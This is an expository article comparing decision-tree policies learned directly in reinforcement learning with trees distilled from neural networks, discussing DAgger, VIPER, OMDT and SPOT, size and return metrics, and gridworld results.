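# Decision-tree policies learned directly or distilled from neural networks: size and return compared

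## Tree policies, the two ways to obtain them, and how size and return are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Most of the successful policies of the past decade are neural networks, and nobody can read their thousands or millions of parameters as a set of rules. A decision tree is a readable alternative that chooses an action through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a speed is below a threshold. A person can follow the chain by hand if the tree is small.

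There are two ways to get a tree policy. Direct learning searches for a tree that collects as much reward as possible. Distillation trains a neural network first and then fits a tree that copies the network's actions. The two methods can produce trees of different sizes, so a comparison depends on how one measures size and return.

### Decision processes and neural agents

The usual mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. The return of a policy π is the expected sum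 of the rewards it collects:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ·R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ²·R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so reported returns depend on γ. CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart must balance a pole by moving left or right, gives a reward of 1 per step for at most 500 steps. A perfect episode therefore has a return of 500 without discounting, but only about 99 with γ = 0.99.

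The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The value V*(s) is the return from acting optimally from state s onward, which equals the largest Q-value in that state. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network estimates the Q-value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs action probabilities. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much each update changes the policy.

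### A tree that a person can read

In a tree policy, each inner node compares one feature of the state with a threshold, and each leaf specifies an action. To choose an action, the policy starts at the root and follows the left or right branch after each comparison until it reaches a leaf.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, print a CartPole tree with four leaves. The state has four features: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The tree needs only the two that describe the pole. Its root tests which way the pole is turning, and a second test on either side checks which way it leans. The four paths read as follows:

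- turning left, leaning left: move left;
- turning left, leaning right: move right;
- turning right, leaning right: move right;
- turning right, leaning left: move left.

Moving the cart towards the side on which the pole leans accelerates the pole back the other way. The two halves of the tree are almost the same, so the policy is nearly equivalent to always moving the cart in the direction of the lean.

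This kind of reading no longer works once a tree has a few hundred leaves. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) call a deep tree explainable, because one can always list the tests that led to an action, but not "simulatable", because a person can't carry out the computation unaided. This limit is the main reason to care about size. Size also matters for formal verification, because a proof that a controller never does something dangerous has to go through the tree's branches, and fewer branches make the proof faster.

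### Distillation step by step

Distillation turns the search for a policy into supervised learning, where the inputs are states and the labels are the actions of a trained policy, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher acts in the environment for a while, and CART is then usually used to fit a tree that predicts its actions from the recorded states. CART grows the tree greedily, one split at a time. The tree's size is limited by setting a maximum depth or number of leaves.

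When a small tree chooses the actions, its mistakes can lead to states that the teacher never visited and for which the tree has no labels. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a copy that errs with probability ε on the states the teacher visits can make up to T²ε errors in an episode of T steps. With one error in a thousand and 200 steps, that is 40 errors, compared with an expected 0.2 if errors did not lead to further errors.

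Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects labels in the states that the copy itself visits. Applied to trees, and with the training of the teacher included, the procedure runs like this:

1. Train a teacher, for instance a DQN.
2. Let the teacher play, and store every visited state together with the teacher's action there.
3. Fit a tree to the stored pairs, within the size limit.
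4. Let the tree play. For every state it visits, look up the action that the teacher would take, and add the pair to the store.
5. Fit a new tree to the whole store, and go back to step 4.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in validation.

DAgger guarantees that J ≤ J_teacher + u·T·ε_N plus a constant, where J is cost, so lower is better. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a wrong action loses the reward for the rest of the episode, as when the pole falls, u itself grows with T and the extra cost is again quadratic in T.

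The term ε_N, the error of the best policy in the permitted class on the collected states, matters as much as u. It may be close to zero for a neural student, but for a tree with eight leaves it may be large however many rounds one runs, because no tree that small can reproduce the teacher. A large ε_N makes the guarantee very weak.

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, observed that a Q-learning teacher also carries information about which disagreements matter, and they built VIPER, now the standard distillation method for trees, around it. Each state gets the weight

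w(s) = V*(s) − min over a of Q*(s, a),

which is the loss from taking the worst available action there. In practice the values come from the teacher. VIPER follows the DAgger loop but adds a step before each fit: it draws a new training set from the store, picking pairs with probability proportional to w(s), and hands that set to CART. CART can then stay as it is, since the weighting sits entirely in the data.

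In an invented example, the teacher's Q-values in state A are 90 for left and 88 for right, so w(A) = 2. In state B they are 10 for left and 90 for right, so w(B) = 80. Suppose the store holds 90 records of A-like states and 10 of B-like states. The total weights are 90 × 2 = 180 and 10 × 80 = 800, so B-like states make up 800/980, or about 82 per cent, of the resampled data, against 10 per cent of the original. A tree with one leaf too few to get both groups right will then choose the wrong action in A-like states, which loses 2 in Q-value per visit. Fitted to the unweighted data, it would choose wrongly in B-like states and lose 80 per visit.

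The weight w(s) is still a rough measure, because it is only an upper bound on the exact loss, V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)), which depends on the action the tree picks. If state A offered a third action worth 10, its weight would rise to 80, although confusing left with right would still reduce the return by only 2. Teachers trained with policy gradients have no Q-function, so for them Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with the logarithm of the action probability. The weight then reflects how unlikely the teacher is to take its least likely action, which need not track how much reward is at stake.

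Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which the policy that agrees more with the teacher earns less. In a corridor, a reward of T lies on the left behind a single "down" move, and a reward smaller by less than 1 lies at the right end. The teacher goes left and then down. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in one state and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full amount. Counting disagreements ranks the left policy higher, but a loss based on Q-values ranks the right policy higher. Q-value weighting also reduces tree size on Atari Pong, where VIPER reaches a perfect score with 769 nodes, about a tenth of what DAgger needs.

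VIPER still depends on the teacher. Its Q-values measure how much return a mistake loses if the teacher chooses every later action, but in deployment the small tree chooses them. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a size-limited student therefore wastes leaves copying the teacher in regions the student will never reach.

Kohler and colleagues give a small example of a related problem, on a two-by-two grid with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with a single test solves the task by going right in the left column and down in the right column. The teacher, though, may go left once it is in the goal, which doesn't lower its return but means that its policy uses three different actions. A tree with one test has two leaves and can represent only two actions, so copying the teacher exactly takes a bigger tree than solving the task.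 Whether this happens depends on how the teacher breaks ties between equally good actions.

### Direct learning

Direct methods use no teacher and evaluate a tree by the reward it collects. This is difficult to optimize because a tree has no useful gradient. A small change to a threshold has no effect until some state crosses it, and then the action changes abruptly. Five families of methods handle this problem differently.

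*Exact optimisation on a known model.* If all states, transition probabilities and rewards are known, one can write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Vos and Verwer's OMDT does this with a variable x(s, a) for the discounted frequency of taking action a in state s. It maximises the sum of x(s, a) times the expected reward, and forces x(s, a) to zero unless the tree sends s to a leaf that names a. Given enough time, the solver proves that no better tree of the same size exists. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the large program into steps. It repeatedly evaluates the current tree, then solves a smaller program for the tree that improves on it most. Its proof of optimality covers each step. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko,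 Češka and colleagues, 2025) searches for near-optimal trees of minimal depth, using a logical solver to check whether a candidate policy fits into a tree.

Vos and Verwer's later method, DTPO, trains a tree with policy gradients and needs only a simulator. It runs the current tree for a batch of steps (10,000 by default), estimates which actions did better than expected, and computes how the action probabilities in the visited states should change. It then fits a new regression tree to the updated probabilities and keeps it if the training objective improves. When training ends, each leaf keeps only its most probable action. DTPO counts as direct because the tree doesn't imitate a neural policy, although a neural network estimates state values during training.

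A soft tree sends each input down both branches of every test, with weights that vary smoothly. This makes the tree differentiable, so PPO can train it like a neural network. Its tests may also mix several features. Making the policy readable requires hardening the tree after training, so that each test uses a single feature and a sharp threshold. The hardened tree can perform much worse than the soft one.

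One can also enumerate small trees and run each of them. *In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a backtracking search that does this against a black-box environment, without a model or gradients. For a tree of fixed shape with n tests, a set of P candidate tests and A actions, the number of trees grows as Pⁿ·Aⁿ⁺¹. With 40 candidate tests and two actions, three tests give about a million trees and seven give about 42 trillion, so whether the method is practical depends on how many trees it can skip.

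*Tree building as a decision process.* Topin and colleagues proposed in 2021 letting the agent build the tree as it acts. In each state, the agent can either take a real action or query a piece of information, such as whether x ≤ 1, and it sees only the information it has queried so far. A sequence of queries followed by an action traces one path through a tree, and the reward penalty for each query sets the trade-off between a shallow tree and a high return. Standard reinforcement learning can in principle solve the problem with these queries added.

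Kohler and colleagues instead divide the methods into parametric ones, which fix the shape of the tree in advance, and non-parametric ones, which let the shape grow. They class DTPO as parametric, but the label fits badly because DTPO regrows the tree from scratch in every iteration.

Distillation and direct learning also overlap. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distil a large tree, then prune it by rerunning the policy in the environment and accepting only cuts that maintain the return. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise apply their search to a tree obtained from a fixed policy. On a problem with 1.5 million states, they shrink the given tree by 90 per cent while losing 1 per cent of the optimal performance.

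### What counts as size

Depth is the length of the longest path from root to leaf. A tree of depth D has at most 2^D leaves and 2^D − 1 decision nodes. In papers, "nodes" sometimes means only decision nodes and sometimes includes leaves, which roughly doubles the count.

| Depth | Most leaves | Most decision nodes | Most nodes of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
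| 4 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2,047 |

Vos and Verwer describe their depth-3 trees as having 7 decision nodes. Bastani and colleagues count leaves as nodes too, so a tree with one test and two leaves has 3 nodes, and their 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 decision nodes, so either number can be calculated from the other. Depth gives only a range for the number of leaves. For example, a tree of depth 10 can have anything from 11 to 1,024 leaves.

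A fitting procedure may also produce splits with the same action on both sides. Merging each such pair of leaves into one, and repeating this up the tree, doesn't change any decision, so a size count taken before merging overstates what the policy uses. Ringer and Tokic merge leaves this way after each pruning step, and Vos and Verwer do it for every tree in their 2024 comparison, including VIPER's.

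Even after merging, a tree may be larger than necessary. If the two halves of the CartPole tree above used the same angle threshold, the root test would be redundant, but merging would not remove it because each pair of sibling leaves holds two different actions. Pruning goes further than merging and can change the policy, so the return has to be checked afterwards. Ringer and Tokic pruned a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance.

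The size of an unpruned tree may reflect the size limit more than the task. Ringer and Tokic let their distilled trees grow to 1,024 leaves, and report that the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task requires because the limit allowed it. Trees with the same number of leaves can also differ in how much there is to read. Some methods put a linear formula in each leaf, or test a weighted combination of features in each node, so eight leaves in such a tree involve much more reading than eight plain actions. Ringer and Tokic concede that a larger tree over clearly understandable features may be easier to read than a smaller one, and they leave the question to user studies.

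### What counts as return

Raw returns cannot be compared across tasks. CartPole runs up to 500, while Pendulum, another standard control problem, runs from large negative numbers up to 0. Normalised return puts them on one scale:

normalised return = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

A random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 1. For example, if random play returns 20 on a task and the reference policy returns 500, a tree that returns 476 scores (476 − 20)/(500 − 20) = 456/480 = 0.95.

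A tree can score below 0. One that returns 8 on the same task scores −12/480, or about −0.03. Vos and Verwer point out that even the best tree of a given size can do worse than random play. A tree with eight leaves can select at most eight different actions and always makes the same choice in the same state, while random play tries every action.

Whether a tree can score above 1 depends on the reference policy. Vos and Verwer's 2023 experiments use the unrestricted optimal policy, which no tree can beat, but computing it requires a full model of the problem. Other experiments usually use the neural teacher, and teachers vary in quality. On LunarLander, where a craft must land on a pad, Ringer and Tokic's PPO teacher averages a return of 149 and the tree distilled from it averages 233, so the tree's score above 1 is due at least as much to a weak teacher as to a strong tree.

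Some studies skip the random baseline and report the tree's return as a percentage of the teacher's. This works tolerably when returns are positive and random play scores close to zero. It fails on Pendulum, where Ringer and Tokic's tree returns −207 and its teacher −174, so the tree scores 119 per cent even though it did worse. Ringer and Tokic avoid the problem in their plots by drawing horizontal lines for the teacher, random play and the return at which the task counts as solved. The solved threshold is partly a convention, since Pendulum has no official one and they set it at −200.

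### Equal size or equal return

The matching size is the smallest number of leaves at which a tree's return comes within a stated tolerance of the neural agent's return, so it depends on the tolerance. If the neural agent scores 1, a tree that scores 0.95 matches it at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01.

Returns do not always fall steadily as a tree shrinks, which makes it harder to find the smallest tree that reaches a given return. In one of Ringer and Tokic's pruning runs, on the version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the tree reaches 90 per cent of the teacher's return with 1,024 leaves, 62 per cent with 126 and 78 per cent with 32. A search for the smallest tree with at least 75 per cent of the teacher's return would miss the 32-leaf tree if it stopped at the first tree that fell short. The spread around each average is also wide (206 ± 91 for the 32-leaf tree), so part of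 the rise from 62 to 78 per cent may be noise.

When two methods are up for comparison, one can hold the size fixed and ask which tree earns more, or hold the return fixed and ask which tree is smaller. The answers can disagree. Take these invented normalised returns:

| Leaves | Distilled tree | Directly learned tree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

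At 8 leaves, the directly learned tree has a return 0.10 higher than the distilled tree. If the task requires a return of 0.90, direct learning also needs fewer leaves, 8 against 16. If it requires 0.95, distillation reaches it with 16 leaves, while direct learning does not reach it at any size in the table. The better method therefore depends on the tree size tested, with direct learning clearly ahead at 8 leaves and distillation clearly ahead at 32. The number of random seeds and the amount of simulated experience each method receives can also shift the curves.

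Most published comparisons fix the size of the tree and compare returns. Vos and Verwer limit trees to depth 3 in their 2023 experiments and to 16 leaves in their main 2024 comparison. Bastani and colleagues instead looked for the smallest tree that reached each of several scores on Pong, but both methods they compared were forms of distillation. Fixed-size results can show how large a tree each method needs to reach a given return only if the experiment was repeated at several sizes.

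## Gridworlds and other small problems where the best small tree can be computed

If a problem has only a few hundred states and a complete model, one can compute the best tree of a given size and measure how far a distilled tree falls short of it. Standard algorithms can also find the optimal policy, and using it as the teacher rules out a poorly trained network as the cause of any shortfall. Vos and Verwer made this comparison in 2023 with OMDT, their mixed-integer program for tree policies.

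### How OMDT finds the best tree

The textbook linear program for a Markov decision process has one variable per state, which stands for the state's value. The policy appears in it only indirectly, which makes it hard to add the demand that the policy be a small tree. Vos and Verwer therefore use the dual program, an equivalent formulation whose variables, the discounted frequencies x(s, a), describe the policy itself. The objective is the return:

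maximise Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

The flow constraint keeps these frequencies consistent with the rules of the problem. The agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for every state s

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σₛ′ Σₐ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a in state s′ leads to s.

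In an invented problem with γ = 0.99, the agent starts in state A, where it earns 0.5 per step for staying. It can also move, for no reward, to state B, where it stays forever and earns 1 per step. If it always stays in A, the constraint x(A, stay) = 1 + 0.99 · x(A, stay) gives a frequency of 100 and a return of 50. If it moves, then x(A, move) = 1 and x(B, stay) = 0.99 + 0.99 · x(B, stay), which gives a frequency of 99 in B and a return of 99. The choice in A changes the frequency of B from 0 to 99, and the program takes this into account when it picks the action in A.

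The remaining constraints force the policy to be a tree. Vos and Verwer fix its shape in advance as a full tree of the chosen depth. The solver then assigns exactly one feature and one threshold to each inner node, and exactly one action to each leaf. Before solving, the program tabulates which side of every possible threshold each state lies on, so choosing a test also determines which states go left and which go right. In every state that reaches a leaf, the policy must take only that leaf's action.

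The last constraint, x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a), links the tree to the frequencies. Here π(s, a) is 1 if the tree picks action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The constant M must be at least as large as any possible frequency. The frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in the example above, so M can be set to that value.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, then searches for the best assignment. While it runs, it keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that shape. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal once the relative gap between its return and the bound is below 0.01 per cent.

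The program grows with the number of states. Most of its constraints come from the rule about leaves and actions, which needs one for every combination of state, action and leaf. For tic-tac-toe at depth 3, that makes 2,424 × 9 × 8 = 174,528 of the 218,175 constraints. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the size of the program, but it is often far shorter. The smallest gridworld has 6 possible tests and 4 actions, so there are 6⁷ × 4⁸, or about 18 billion, ways to fill a depth-3 tree. The solver proved its tree optimal in two seconds.

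### OMDT and VIPER at depth 3

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees of depth 3 for both methods. Each run had at most two hours on one processor core, and each experiment had three repeats. VIPER learned from the exact Q-values of a teacher computed by value iteration, an algorithm that updates the value of every state until the values stop changing.

The problems have between 16 and 2,424 states. In Frozenlake, a player crosses a grid of slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Each move goes in the chosen direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability one third. In 3D navigation, a robot crosses a block of 5 × 5 × 5 cells, and every cell has its own chance of destroying it. In the three system administrator problems, each with a different network layout, the agent chooses which computer to reboot as crashes spread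 through the network. In tiger and antelope, the agent chases prey that jumps away at random. Xor consists of 200 random points in a square, where one action is right in two diagonally opposite quarters and the other in the remaining two. The rest are blackjack, stock ordering, a traffic light and tic-tac-toe against a random opponent.

The table gives mean normalised returns, where 1 is the unrestricted optimal policy.

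| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours | Seconds until proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 315 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 |
| Frozenlake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Frozenlake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98 |
| Frozenlake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 | none |
| Inventory | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2,533 |
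| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | none |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.58 | none |
| System administrator, tree layout | 128 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | none |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 | none |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 | none |
| Traffic light | 361 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1,219 |
| Xor | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 |

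Vos and Verwer write that OMDT wins on 11 of the 13 problems, but three of those are ties at 1.00, which leaves 8 strict wins and 2 losses. Some of the wins are small, such as 1.00 against 0.98 on the traffic light problem. On Frozenlake 12×12, Xor and tiger and antelope, however, the distilled tree misses most of the return that a tree of the same depth can achieve.

The solver proved optimality on 7 of the 13 problems, and on 6 of those 7 it finished sooner than VIPER. VIPER took about 2,250 seconds on many of the problems because it spends much of its time running policies. Where the solver did not prove optimality, OMDT's score is only the best it found in two hours. With a five-minute limit, OMDT would have scored lower than VIPER on 7 of the 13 problems.

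On tic-tac-toe, OMDT ran out of time and stopped far from the best depth-3 tree. It scored 0.61 at depth 2 but 0.43 at depth 3, even though a depth-3 tree can reproduce any depth-2 tree, so the best possible score cannot fall as depth increases. VIPER found a depth-3 tree that scored 0.80 in 21 seconds. Because OMDT's search was unfinished, this result is not evidence against optimising return as a goal. OMDT's other loss, 0.58 against 0.59, is within the standard error.

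### Which method needs the smaller tree

An appendix to the same paper repeats the experiment at depths 1 to 4, which makes it possible to hold the return fixed and compare sizes. At a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest depth at which each method matches the optimal policy is as follows:

| Problem | OMDT | VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1 | 1 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic light | 2 | 2 |
| 3D navigation | 3 | 3 |
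| Frozenlake 4×4 | 3 | 4 |
| Frozenlake 8×8 | 3 | 4 |
| Xor | 2 | more than 4 |

Neither method reaches 0.95 on the remaining six problems at any depth up to 4. So direct optimisation gives the smaller tree on three of the other seven, usually by one level, which halves the maximum number of leaves. On the last four, both methods need the same depth, which for blackjack and stock ordering is a single test.

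VIPER also catches up as the trees get larger. It leads on no problem at depths 1 and 2, on two at depth 3 and on three at depth 4. Deeper trees can copy more of the teacher, and the solver has more trouble finishing. The winner changes in Vos and Verwer's 2024 experiments, which use a simulator to train trees with up to 16 leaves on the same 13 problems.

Vos and Verwer also ran dtcontrol, a tool from 2020 that turns a given policy into a tree with no size limit. It reproduces the teacher's action in every state, so its trees always score exactly 1. On 3D navigation it needed 68 decision nodes, while OMDT reached the same return with 7. The difference is mostly due to exact copying, since VIPER imitated the same teacher on the same problem and also reached 1.00 at depth 3. A smaller exact copy may exist, because dtcontrol splits recursively by criteria such as information gain, as Andriushchenko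 and colleagues describe, and does not search for the smallest tree.

### Leaves for states that only the teacher visits

VIPER does badly on Frozenlake 12×12, even though its teacher is optimal, because its tree uses some of its few leaves on a part of the grid that the player never reaches. Vos and Verwer ran both trees 10,000 times and plotted the paths. The teacher often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER's tree copies its moves there, but a player who follows the tree stays in the left-hand part. Too few leaves remain for that part, so the tree sends the player into holes.

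Following DAgger, VIPER collects states that its own trees visit, but it also keeps the teacher's states, and CART fits the combined dataset however long VIPER runs. In OMDT, a state that the tree never reaches has frequency zero, so the action there adds nothing to the objective, and using a leaf on that state would not improve it.

Larger trees did not help VIPER here either. On Frozenlake 12×12 it scored 0.30 at depth 2 and 0.19 at depths 3 and 4. The drop is about the size of the standard error, so the extra leaves may not have done any harm. OMDT's score rose from 0.34 at depth 2 to 0.68 at depth 3 and 0.81 at depth 4.

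Wasted leaves cannot explain all of VIPER's losses. In Xor, every action sends the agent to a random point, so all policies visit the same states equally often and no region is reached only by the teacher. A wrong action lowers the reward by exactly 2 in every state, so VIPER's weights make no difference. A tree with four leaves can copy the teacher perfectly, but VIPER scored 0.13 at depth 2.

The cause is CART's greedy search, which doesn't look ahead to later cuts. A cut through the middle of the square leaves each half with about as many points for one action as for the other, so it hardly improves the fit until each half is cut again. An exact search for the tree that best imitates the teacher would have scored 1.00 on Xor. Vos and Verwer did not include such a method, so their comparison does not show how much imitation and greedy fitting each contribute to the gap on problems where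 both could contribute. The Frozenlake paths are good evidence for wasted leaves, but they come from a single problem.

### Ties between equally good actions

Kohler and colleagues isolate another weakness of imitation on the two-by-two grid from the previous section. In the goal, every action pays a reward and leaves the agent where it is. These are the optimal actions:

| | Left column | Right column |
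|---|---|---|
| Top row | right or down | down |
| Bottom row | right | any of the four (goal) |

With two free choices in the top left and four in the goal, there are 2 × 4 = 8 optimal policies. A tree with a single test can copy only two of them. One is the policy described earlier, where the tree tests the column, and the other goes down in the top row and right in the bottom row. In four of the remaining six policies, the teacher goes left or up in the goal, so the tree needs a third leaf for a third action. The last two policies use only "right" and "down", but they use one of these actions in just one cell, and no single test can separate one cell from the other three.

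Suppose the teacher, whose return is optimal, goes right in the top left cell and keeps choosing "left" once it reaches the goal. It stays in the goal for the rest of the episode, so most of the records from the right column are labelled "left". A one-test tree that imitates these records goes right in the left column and left in the right column. An agent that follows this tree from the top left moves back and forth along the top row forever and earns nothing.

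To see how often this happens, Kohler and colleagues trained teachers by Q-learning for 10,000 steps, over 100 random seeds, with two rules for breaking ties. Both rules led to optimal teachers. When the teacher broke ties by taking the first action in a fixed list, it usually went left in the goal, and DAgger and VIPER found an optimal one-test tree less often than with random tie-breaking. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found one. The experiment appears in a supplement that may not have been peer reviewed.

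In principle, the tie in the goal should not affect VIPER, because a state whose four actions have the same Q-value gets zero weight and drops out of the data. But Q-learning only estimates these values, and small differences between the estimates may keep the goal in the training set. The example is a toy, but such ties are common in gridworlds, where two routes often have the same length. Ties may also account for some of dtcontrol's 68 nodes, because an exact copy has to reproduce every arbitrary choice.

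### A different target for distillation

These failures leave room for a reply: distillation could keep its teacher and stop rewarding agreement for its own sake. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, fit the tree to an estimate of the return it will lose. They start from the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which compares taking action a in state s with following the teacher there. For an optimal teacher it is zero for the best actions and negative for the others. The returns of the tree and the teacher obey an exact equation:

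J(tree) = J(teacher) + Σₛ ρ(s) · A(s, tree(s)),

where ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits that the tree itself makes to s. In OMDT's notation, ρ(s) is the sum of x(s, a) over the actions.

The equation shows why leaves are wasted. The teacher's advantages correctly measure the loss from mistakes, provided that one sums them over the states the tree visits. In an invented example, suppose a tree has one spare leaf, which can correct a mistake in either region R or region L, and each mistake lowers the return by 5 per visit. Region R accounts for 60 per cent of the teacher's states and none of the tree's, while region L accounts for 10 per cent of the teacher's and half of the tree's. On the teacher's data, the leaf appears to add 3 per step in R and 0.5 in L, but on the tree's own visits it adds nothing in R and 2.5 in L.

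Nobody knows the tree's visits before the tree exists, and they change with every split. Li and colleagues therefore use the teacher's recorded states D in place of ρ and minimise

Σ over s in D of −A(s, tree(s)).

Unlike VIPER, this criterion penalizes each action separately. In the earlier example of a state with Q-values of 90, 88 and 10, VIPER weights the state by 80 whichever mistake the tree makes, while the new criterion gives a penalty of 2 for the second action and 80 for the third. Actions tied for best get no penalty, so on the two-by-two grid the teacher's choice of action in the goal would no longer matter. Li and colleagues did not test gridworlds, though.

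The substitution of D for ρ is harmless only if the tree visits roughly the same states as the teacher, which means a large tree. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion leads to larger trees than plain imitation, and for small trees they add a penalty α for each disagreement with the teacher:

Σ over s in D of −A(s, tree(s)) + α · [tree(s) ≠ teacher(s)].

Li and colleagues also had to change how the tree grows. A split does not reduce the cost if the same action has the lowest cost on both sides, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing among such splits. They replace the cost with an entropy, which measures how evenly the costs are spread over the actions and can still improve in that case.

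In their main experiment, every method learned only from the teacher's recorded games. The tasks were CartPole, MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to swing its way up a hill, and Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing up its free end. Trees had at most 1 to 63 nodes, and the returns are averages over ten runs. On CartPole, where the teacher returns 200, they were:

| Nodes | Plain imitation | VIPER without new data | Advantage only | Advantage and penalty |
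|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Using the advantage alone fails badly on small trees. With 3 nodes, its return is a tenth of plain imitation's, and it does better only at 31 nodes. Adding the penalty fixes this, but at 3 nodes the result is still no better than plain imitation.

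Li and colleagues report the highest return for their method in 15 of 18 settings across the three tasks. However, they compared four variants of it with three rivals, and picked α from five values by the return it gave. On its own, the variant in the last column beats plain imitation in 11 settings, ties in 1 and loses in 6. The table gives no spread for the returns, and nearly all the trees on Acrobot beat the teacher's −102, so that task is of little use for measuring how well a tree preserves a teacher's return. The results suggest a modest improvement at sizes from about 7 nodes upwards.

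The criterion made a larger difference on Pong, where Li and colleagues combined it with VIPER's resampling and limited every tree to a size of 80. VIPER scored −7.6 when it learned only from the teacher's games. With the new criterion, the tree did about as well as standard VIPER, which collects new states with its own trees, and the states it visited were closer to the teacher's (a discrepancy of 0.09 against 0.34). The version with the penalty scored slightly higher than plain imitation on a commercial fighting game (195 against 188) and a driving simulator (16.0 against 15.4), but these differences are well within the spread of the results.

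### SPOT and problems with thousands of states

OMDT handles the tree's own visits exactly, at the price of one large program that contains the whole decision process. SPOT, the stepwise method of Xiong and colleagues, avoids that program. It starts with a random policy. In each round it holds the current policy's state values fixed and finds the tree that maximises

Σₛ Φ(s) · Q(s, tree(s)),

where Q comes from the current policy and Φ(s) is a weight for state s. After the last round, it returns the best tree it has seen. The sum has the same form as the criterion of Li and colleagues, since Q and the advantage differ only by V(s), which does not depend on the new tree. The previous tree has taken the place of the neural teacher.

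Because the values stay fixed within a round, the states depend on one another only through the tree they share. SPOT uses this in a branch-and-bound search, which divides the possible trees into regions and discards every region that cannot contain a better tree than the best one so far. It branches only on the tests and the leaf actions, whereas OMDT's solver may have to branch on variables that exist separately for every state. To get an upper bound for a region, SPOT finds the best result that any tree in the region could give each state, then adds up these results. No single shared tree can exceed this sum. Computing each state's part of the bound requires only a quick pass over the leaves that state could reach, and the work is easy to divide among processor cores.

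SPOT's search is much faster than Gurobi at solving a single round. On a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, Gurobi took 11,528 seconds to solve one round at depth 3, while SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten cores. On a network model with 7,958 states, Gurobi failed to finish in 14,800 seconds, while SPOT's search took 43 seconds. Neither finished on tic-tac-toe or tiger-and-antelope. These times compare two solvers on one round of SPOT, so they do not show how much faster SPOT is than OMDT from start to finish.

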